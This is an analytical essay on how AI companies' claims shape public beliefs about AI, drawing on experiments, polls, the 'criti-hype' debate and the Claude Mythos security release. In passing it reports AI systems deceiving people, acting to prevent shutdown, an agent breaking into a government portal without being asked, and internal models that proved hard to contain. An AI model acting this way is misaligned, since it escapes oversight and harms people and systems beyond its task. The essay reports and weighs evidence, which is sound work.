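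The same reasoning can make people underrate AI. A failure on an easy question lowered expectations more than a failure on a hard one, so a widely shared screenshot of a silly mistake may persuade people that a chatbot is useless for difficult work. Dreyfuss and Raux also built a mathematical model in which a firm that reasons this way adopts AI too late, then uses it even for tasks its employees do better.

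Dreyfuss and Raux knew how often ChatGPT was right, so they could show that people's beliefs were mistaken. Brodeur and colleagues could show only that beliefs had changed, not that they had become less accurate, since a reader who learns how much electricity AI uses may well end up closer to the truth.

The version of ChatGPT tested is out of date, and today's leading models would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly. But models still perform unevenly in other areas, so the mistake probably still matters there.

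### Single sittings and paid readers

None of these experiments measured how long a change in belief lasts. Hou and colleagues' participants finished in 38 minutes on average and answered the final questions right after reading. Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment nine months after the first, but with new participants, so it shows that the effect can be repeated, not that it persists.

Experience seems to weaken the effect of such messages. In the second experiment, viewers of the companion video who worked with Theta's answers before rating language models gave an average rating of 5.41 for cognitive capacities, against 5.83 among viewers who hadn't yet used Theta. Customers may likewise revise beliefs they got from an advertisement once they start using the product, at least for tasks where they can see its mistakes.

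Most of the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, and 61% of their sample was under 40. These people read far more carefully than someone scrolling past an advertisement, so the experiments probably overstate the effect of a single message. But real audiences see hundreds of messages, whose effects may add up or cancel out.

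*Safety Nudges* (2026) followed people for two weeks to study reminders built into chatbots. Users looked more critically at individual answers while the reminders were on, but their overall trust in chatbots barely changed. The study compared one week with the next, so something other than the reminders may have caused the difference.

The experiments also mostly measured what people said. Brodeur and colleagues' participants didn't buy a subscription, and when Chen and colleagues did observe behaviour, their videos had little effect on it.

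### The vendor as speaker

No published experiment appears to have presented people with the same claim about AI from a vendor and from someone independent, and also told some of them what the vendor stands to gain. Such an experiment would show whether people correct for a seller's motives, so its absence is the main gap in the evidence. The scientist and journalist in Brodeur and colleagues' study had nothing to sell. Hou and colleagues used texts by OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, but didn't test whether it mattered who had written them. Chen and colleagues note that they did not test the effect of a message's source, such as an industry executive.

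Research on persuasive chatbots offers some hints. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short message stating that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's political party made it 28% less persuasive, which left people further from the truth. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were also harder to persuade when a banner told them the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings given before the conversation, and one of its studies also told some people the chatbot's specific motives.

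Commercial motives may be harder to convey. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 shoppers in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored products. Labels like those on ordinary shopping websites were not enough to make the steering obvious. But buyers can be suspicious without prompting. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that Kickstarter crowdfunding projects did worse when their creators disclosed using AI, and tested whether suspicion of AI washing was one reason.

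The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Four groups could watch the same two-minute claim about a product. The speaker would be either the vendor's chief executive or an independent tester, and each version would be shown with or without a sentence on what the speaker earns if people believe the claim. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each, so the experiment would need about 1,600, fewer than Brodeur and colleagues recruited. The researchers should choose a product whose accuracy they have already measured, so they can tell whether the extra sentence makes people's beliefs more accurate or only makes people more suspicious. They could also question the same people again a month later, and repeat the experiment with a warning about AI's dangers in place of the sales claim.

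## What the public believes, and whom it trusts

Experiments measure the immediate effect of a single video or article. Polls record what people think after years of advertising, news and their own use of AI. Some poll questions have right answers, such as whether AI can translate a letter, while others measure only how people feel about AI.

### What Americans think AI can do

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. The polling firm Bryson Gillette reports the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). For each item on a list, respondents said that AI can already do it, estimated how many years it will take, or said that it never will. The firm marked 16 answers as right or wrong. About 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15%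 got 7 or fewer.

Most people recognized that AI can recommend films and translate accurately, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to stop people shutting it down. So people knew more about the abilities vendors advertise than about the ones that would deter customers. Vendors' influence on public knowledge would produce this pattern, but so would everyday use, since almost everyone has received a film recommendation and very few have watched a model resist being switched off.

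People who scored high on knowledge of AI used it about as often as everyone else, and 47% of them were 55 or older. Low scorers tended to be younger and were more likely to trust vendors, and 78% had no college degree. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, low scorers most often chose the technology companies, while high scorers most often chose international scientific organizations.

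That last result is less reliable than it looks. The low group has only about 300 people, so its percentages could be off by about 6 points. It would also include people who clicked through the survey without reading, because random answers to 16 questions with six options each would produce fewer than three right answers on average.

Americans know more about hallucinations. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin in October 2025. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53% had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 9% believed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. But 42% agreed that generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do", which is close to IBM's old slogan about computers. The slogan described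 IBM's machines fairly well, but it is a poor description of an AI agent that breaks into a government portal without being asked.

### Experts, the public and the 80% that should be 18%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, describes wide gaps between AI experts and the American public. It reports that experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of US working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

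The 80% is a mistake. The report's own text gives 18%, as does the original study, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The real gap for 2030 is therefore 8 points, not 70. The report's text also gives 18% for 2027, but the experts' forecast for that year was 8%, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, which quotes the results.

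The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, recruited 339 experts from universities, industry and policy groups, 60 "superforecasters" who did well in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. The table shows some of their median forecasts from 2025.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US working hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
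| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Adults who use an AI companion daily, 2040 | 30% | 20% |
| Share of new US drug sales from drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions and more on 21%. Many of the public respondents had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies, so the institute reweighted their answers to match the population. People who never volunteer for research may differ from the experts even more.

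However, some of these expert forecasts already look too low. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In August and September 2025 the experts put it at 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040, and the public gave similar answers. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a year later. Only 23% of the experts, and 6% of the public, had expected AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

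One surprise proves little, because events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. But the experts have tended to underestimate technical progress. In spring 2026, their median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours in May. Forecasts about working hours or self-driving taxis could still turn out too high, because they depend on employers, regulators and customers as well as on the software.

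Experts have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, while the public's have barely changed. The institute asked both groups in 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

### Does the public underestimate AI?

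On balance, the public probably underestimates AI, at least for technical work. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task pollsters asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice. The share who say so has fallen by 7 points for driving and 5 for medical advice. The belief about medical advice is at least open to question, since Microsoft's system diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist doctors, though that was a specialized system, not the chatbot on most people's phones.

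Few people seem disappointed with the pace of AI progress, though many should be by now if hype had pushed expectations far above reality. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March, about 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and only 8% more slowly. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that 36% thought AI was being made out to be a smaller deal than it is, and 21% a bigger one.

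People's beliefs about the future of AI are weakly held, so the wording of a question can change their answers considerably. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of Americans expected "expert-level" AI within two years. In the LEAP survey, the public's median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks, a much lower bar, was 2037. The Future of Life Institute's respondents had just read a description of expert-level AI that named four companies working to build it. This may have made it seem close, and many respondents had perhaps never thought about the date before.

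### Worry and trust

Experts are also more positive about AI than the public is. The Stanford report cites Pew surveys from 2024 of 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had written or presented papers at AI conferences. Of the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The figures for medical care were 84% and 44%. Many of the experts presumably earn their living from AI, which could influence their answers. But LEAP's 2026 survey also included superforecasters, whom the institute picked for their forecasting record rather than for work in AI. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

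American opinion became more negative between 2025 and 2026.

| Poll and answer | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% | 39% |
| The same, adults under 30 | 36% | 47% |
| Gallup: trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% | 27% |
| The same, adults under 30 | 30% | 20% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in people's own daily lives | 44% | 55% |

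Gallup and Quinnipiac get different levels partly because they give people different answers to choose from. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac offered only harm or good, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side or decline to answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that many people take a middle answer when they can. In all five, more people were negative than positive. In Pew's latest survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

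The longer trend is less clear. Gallup's harm figure was already 40% in 2023, before it fell and rose again, and trust in businesses is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. The change is clearer among under-30s, whose harm figure was 30% in 2023. Monthly polls also fluctuate. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% in September to 46% in October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%.

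People rate AI as riskier for others than for themselves. Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI will be for society, for the average American and "for you personally". On a five-point scale from not risky at all to very risky, 49% chose one of the top two answers for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. About a quarter rated AI's benefits highly in all three cases.

Quinnipiac found a similar pattern for jobs. While 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. These answers can be consistent, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, it would be a disaster for the country but nine in ten workers would still keep their jobs. People may also judge the risk to their own job by their experience of using a chatbot for tasks like email, and the risk to society by what they see in the news.

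### Do people think companies exaggerate?

Many people think companies exaggerate about AI, but the best-known figure concerns AI washing by companies in general, not AI developers' claims about their models. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report by the media-monitoring company Carma, surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. About 59% agreed that "Many companies exaggerate their use of AI and use buzzwords", 15% disagreed and 26% weren't sure. Someone could agree after seeing an advertisement for an "AI-powered" toothbrush and still trust what OpenAI says about its models.

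Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to inflate agreement, because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement. In the same survey, 60% agreed that messages about AI's productivity, speed and accuracy feel relevant and meaningful, and those are the promises vendors most like to make.

Sanchis also reports that trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% worldwide between 2025 and 2026. These figures count only people who named trust as the emotion they felt most strongly when they thought about AI and its impact on society. Someone who trusts AI but feels more excited about it would not be counted, so the rise may only mean that some people's excitement has worn off.

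The public has little trust in AI vendors' leaders as sources. In Carma's survey, people trusted academics most when forming opinions about AI, and chief executives were among the least trusted. Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey also trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, although one in five trusted nobody. Navigator Research found in *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) that people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence over lawmakers. In February, most Americans told YouGov (2026) that companies were investing too much in AI.

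### Credulous or distrustful?

Most people don't trust what AI tells them or think well of AI companies. Only 21% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. This is evidence against some critics' argument that the companies' promotion has made the public credulous.

But people's behavior can differ from their stated opinions. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the year before the poll, and 20% had used it for medical advice. Some of these users may check everything, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment people followed a chatbot about three-quarters of the time even though it was wrong half the time. People could therefore be credulous in their habits but not in their opinions. A minority may also be credulous, such as the low scorers who wanted technology companies to decide how AI develops.

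A rival explanation is that mixing promotion with alarm has made people distrust the whole industry. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) notes that executives have kept issuing job warnings alongside product launches while opinion has soured. Low trust in chief executives and falling trust among under-30s fit this explanation. However, Quinnipiac found that trust in AI-generated information hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, while the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points.

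Worry can also come from believing vendors. A graduate who accepts an executive's forecast that AI will replace office workers has good reason to tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans polled by AP-NORC said AI was developing too fast. People who thought the promises about AI were mostly empty would have less reason to object to its pace. Many Americans seem to doubt the companies' motives while accepting much of what they say about the technology's power.

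Fear of extinction is harder to track because the questions keep changing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In March 2025, YouGov found that 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Fear may have grown, but we can't tell from these figures by how much, because Quinnipiac's "potential threat" is much milder wording than YouGov's.

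### Differences between countries

Both stories have trouble explaining why opinion varies so much around the world, since people in Jakarta and Chicago can use the same chatbots and watch the same launch videos. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, which the Stanford report summarizes, people in Southeast Asia were among the most optimistic about AI, while people in North America and Europe were more sceptical. The share who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. People may find the same marketing less threatening if they expect the state to restrain companies.

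Support for letting companies write the rules also varies by country. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in seven countries. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government rules, Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to companies where the state seems less able to govern complex technology.

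Trust in technology firms made no significant difference to whether people wanted regulation. People who saw AI as risky wanted more regulation, and so did people who knew more about AI.

These comparisons don't clear vendors of responsibility, because Americans hear far more from American executives than Indonesians do, and Chinese users mostly deal with Chinese vendors. North American articles about AI were also more than twice as likely to be negative as those from the other regions Piper and Pearman studied.

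### Why polls cannot isolate vendors' influence

A poll alone can't show how much vendors' messages changed public trust, because it records the combined effect of everything that influenced people. In Gallup's survey, trust in businesses fell by 4 points in a year. Vendors' messages might have lowered it by 5 points while good experiences with chatbots raised it by 1, or the messages might have raised it by 2 while news of layoffs lowered it by 6.

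It is hard to tell how using AI changes people's views of it. Quinnipiac found that the youngest adults were the most familiar with AI and also the most pessimistic about employment, with 81% expecting fewer jobs. Using AI may have convinced them that it can do entry-level work, or they may be pessimistic because they are the ones looking for that work.

Concern about AI may have become more partisan. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rating AI highly risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in a September 2026 poll. Different question wording may explain part of the larger gap. If the parties did diverge in those eleven months, some of the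 recent change in opinion may reflect how people feel about the government rather than about AI or the companies that sell it.

A vendor could measure how its advertising affects beliefs about AI by advertising in some randomly chosen cities and not in others, then polling both. Large advertisers already run such tests to measure sales, so adding a few questions about what people believe AI can do would cost them little. Asking people which advertisements they remember would not isolate the effect, since enthusiasts watch more advertisements and remember them better.

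## Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Some of the fear of AI that pollsters record comes from the companies that build it. Executives and researchers at the leading laboratories have said many times that AI could kill everyone, and several critics think these warnings help the companies sell their products.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, quotes his definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was describing the work of scholars, journalists and film-makers. If a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, a critic who warns that it controls people's minds is repeating the company's sales claim.

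Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* later used the word against the 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a campaign group, uses it for the industry's exaggerated criticism of itself. That is a more serious charge, because an outside critic can spread criti-hype by trusting a vendor too much, whereas a vendor that warns about its own product may be doing it for the money.

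Critics who see the warnings as a sales pitch argue that investors will put a trillion dollars into a company only if they think its technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that such a machine "can surely handle some work emails."

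The warnings also give a company a reason to exist. The argument is that if somebody is going to build a dangerous technology, careful people should build it first, and they need a great deal of money to stay ahead of careless ones. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls this argument both a moral claim and a competitive moat. If legislators accept it, they may write rules that established laboratories can afford to follow and newcomers can't.

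Talk of future catastrophe may also draw attention away from what AI companies are doing now. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Marx (2026) likewise argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the companies' own conduct is the greater threat.

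None of this requires anyone to lie. Seymour doesn't doubt that the people giving these warnings believe them, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

The New Republic adds that Dario Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, 17 days before Anthropic raised $30 billion. The timing is weak evidence of a sales pitch, because companies take weeks or months to arrange a deal of that size, and a company that warns often will often have done so shortly before a deal by chance. If it published one prominent warning every two months, more than a quarter of randomly timed deals would fall within 17 days after a warning.

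### The replies

Many people who warn of AI catastrophe have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. The idea is also much older than today's AI companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The AI industry has certainly helped to spread the idea, but Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* gets the history wrong in calling extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

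People with nothing to sell can also spread what Vinsel calls criti-hype. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that nominally independent warners have led Washington to overestimate what language models can do. He suggests that this made the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, more aggressive in demanding that Anthropic allow military uses Amodei had refused.

Warnings also frighten customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and says several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. The article concludes that fear works on investors and large business customers but is a poor pitch to consumers. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, people who read about catastrophe also lost confidence in safety testing, an effect a vendor is unlikely to want. So the case that warnings are a sales pitch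 is stronger for a company that is raising money than for one that mostly needs subscribers, and the big laboratories need both investment and subscribers.

A vendor that invites regulation can't be sure of getting the kind it wants. If it hopes for mild rules that burden small rivals, it takes a considerable risk by telling senators that its product may kill people.

The last reply is that a motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Suppose a man selling fire extinguishers tells a homeowner that her wiring is dangerous. If he says this at every door, his warning is no evidence about her wiring, but the wiring could still be dangerous, and she should ask an electrician. Some of AI's critics are also impatient with the sales-pitch argument. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, say that calling things hype "falls woefully short" of explaining what is happening.

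Seymour does address whether the claim is true. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, so to say that a machine schemes to survive is to mistake a description of its behaviour for a cause. But a chess program defends its king without having desires, and the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so whether or not it "wanted" anything. His objection works against loose talk of machines with wishes, but much less well against the worry that a capable system may do damage while pursuing a task.

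Warnings about AI also vary widely. At a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the researcher Ramón López de Mántaras saw marketing, distraction and an attempt to shirk responsibility in that narrative. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, saw no basis for saying humanity is close to an existential risk, but thought the danger to cybersecurity clearly deserved concern. Outsiders can test a warning about cybersecurity, and they had a good opportunity to do so in 2026.

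### The launch of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in a widely used video program, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

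Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The plan was for them to repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For many of these flaws, it instead published a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once Anthropic reveals a finding, anyone can check the text against the fingerprint to confirm that the company had the finding in April.

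Opinions were immediately divided. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" (Axios). ScheerPost (2026) argued that talk of destroying the internet makes sense for a company that wants a $1 trillion valuation. The software developer Simon Willison, who sells nothing that competes with Claude, thought restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary (Willison, 2026).

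Altman was also talking about a competitor's product. By 16 April OpenAI was countering with its own cybersecurity model, according to CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026). OpenAI offered this kind of security work to approved users through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It may have seen the same danger or wanted the same customers, but it's hard for Altman to dismiss a competitor's restricted release as marketing when OpenAI was running one too.

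The Mythos warning was tied unusually closely to a sale. The vendor warned companies that attackers would soon have powerful tools, and offered them the same kind of tool for defence. Once the credits ran out, the model cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $125 per million written. Economic theory suggests that vendors will warn freely only of dangers that don't put off buyers, and this danger gave companies a reason to buy quickly.

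Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic put the same underlying model on general sale as Claude Fable 5, which passes risky requests to a weaker model, according to mythos.one, an unofficial website. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models widely once it had better safeguards, so the release followed its stated plan, but a publicity campaign would also have ended with a general release.

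### What outside tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a program has to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that the result can't show whether Mythos could attack a well-defended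 system.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model attacks a flaw that somebody has already described, and the evidence for a leap in that skill was clear.

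It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their average in 2025, but they had also begun to spend far more on looking for them, using credits from Anthropic and similar support from OpenAI. The start-up AISLE says that even small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, got five reports from Mythos, only one of which was a genuine security flaw, and it was minor.

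Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were more than hype. Anthropic's alarming claim about its own product was largely true, and a reader who dismissed it as a sales pitch would have been wrong. Anthropic's timing was also about right, since AISI found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond its earlier trend, in which the length of hacking task that models can complete was already doubling every 4.7 months.

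### The count of fixed flaws

In mid-April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, could attribute one entry in the public catalogue of known flaws to Project Glasswing. By November it had found 442 entries credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. The April count was low mostly because flaws take time to report, fix and publish.

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

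Maintainers had received about 5,100 reports, according to Anthropic, and 217 fixes means that only around 4% of the reported flaws have one. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but that figure is misleading because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked. Anthropic says outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%.

The count also covers only the open-source software flaws that Anthropic itself reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, points out that the count omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic's records of open-source fixes also disagree. Its dashboard gave 421 in September, while its detailed ledger listed 202.

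Anthropic does seem to have overstated how serious the flaws were. It had Claude grade their severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's grades with maintainers' grades for the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The 94.2% figure may also be too high if the reviewers started with the most promising candidates.

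The shortage of fixes reflects the limits of people more than those of the model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) admits that the company can't check findings as fast as its models produce them. AI can't yet reliably write the fixes either. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write repairs for six serious flaws, and both rarely produced a complete one. The shortage undercuts Anthropic's promise that Glasswing would help defenders, but it supports the original warning, because thousands of known, unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

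### Coxon, Hubinger and the staff reports

Outside testers can't check a warning about extinction in the same way, so people tend to judge the speaker instead. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

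Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him publicly and stayed in his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. His estimate concerns future systems, so it doesn't conflict with METR's view that the risk from Anthropic's current models was low. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at the company, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

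Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's similar complaint, made when he left OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to a public that had already turned against data centres, and partly to a cascade in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. Cascades spread true claims as well as false ones, so audience size isn't evidence for or against a claim.

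Jones fairly objects that Coxon offered little detail and no evidence, and that journalists repeated round numbers without questioning them. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and his sincerity and seniority don't make it accurate. But his statement that the problem remains unsolved is better evidence than his estimate, because he works on the problem every day.

Not everyone saw the statements as good publicity. In June the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling", or scaring people for attention (Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*). In September he called the researchers' remarks "stunning" and described them as a company's representatives saying they were building a weapon of mass destruction that they might set off by accident.

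Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Those models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had proved hard to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

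A company's claim that its secret model is too powerful to sell is good advertising for its next model. Worried employees would say the same thing, so readers cannot judge the company's motive from the claim alone.

### What each warning cost

To tell conviction from advertising, it helps to ask which of these acts were costly signals.

| Act | Cost to whoever did it | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
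| Executives' essays and interviews | Some goodwill among consumers | Very little, since a company without any fear could publish the same words |
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos | Nine weeks of general sales, and up to $100 million in credits | Some sincerity, though publicity and new customers repaid part of the cost |
| Hubinger's estimate | Possible trouble with his employer before a share sale | That he means it, although he kept his job |
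| Coxon's resignation | His salary and any future grants of shares | That he means it, but nothing about the company's motives |
| Unnamed staff talking to Axios | The risk of losing their jobs if their employer identifies them | Some sincerity, though readers can't see who took the risk |

The $100 million is weak evidence of sincerity, because it came to a third of 1% of what Anthropic had raised in February, and credits cost the company less than their face value. A large firm might spend that much on advertising. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve an expensive model to everybody, in which case it lost less revenue by restricting it. The catastrophe warning in its prospectus is weak evidence too, because leaving it out would have been legally risky.

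The clearest case of an employee risking money to be free to warn the public came in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He believed this would cost him his shares, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it wouldn't take shares back from former staff, so he kept his, but he didn't know he would when he refused to sign.

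If the motive were purely commercial, companies would warn of dangers that make their products sound strong and would stop once the warnings cost more than they brought in. They would propose only remedies they could accept, and employees who left would have little reason to keep warning. Sincere people would give much the same warnings before they had a product and after they quit, and some would give up money to do so.

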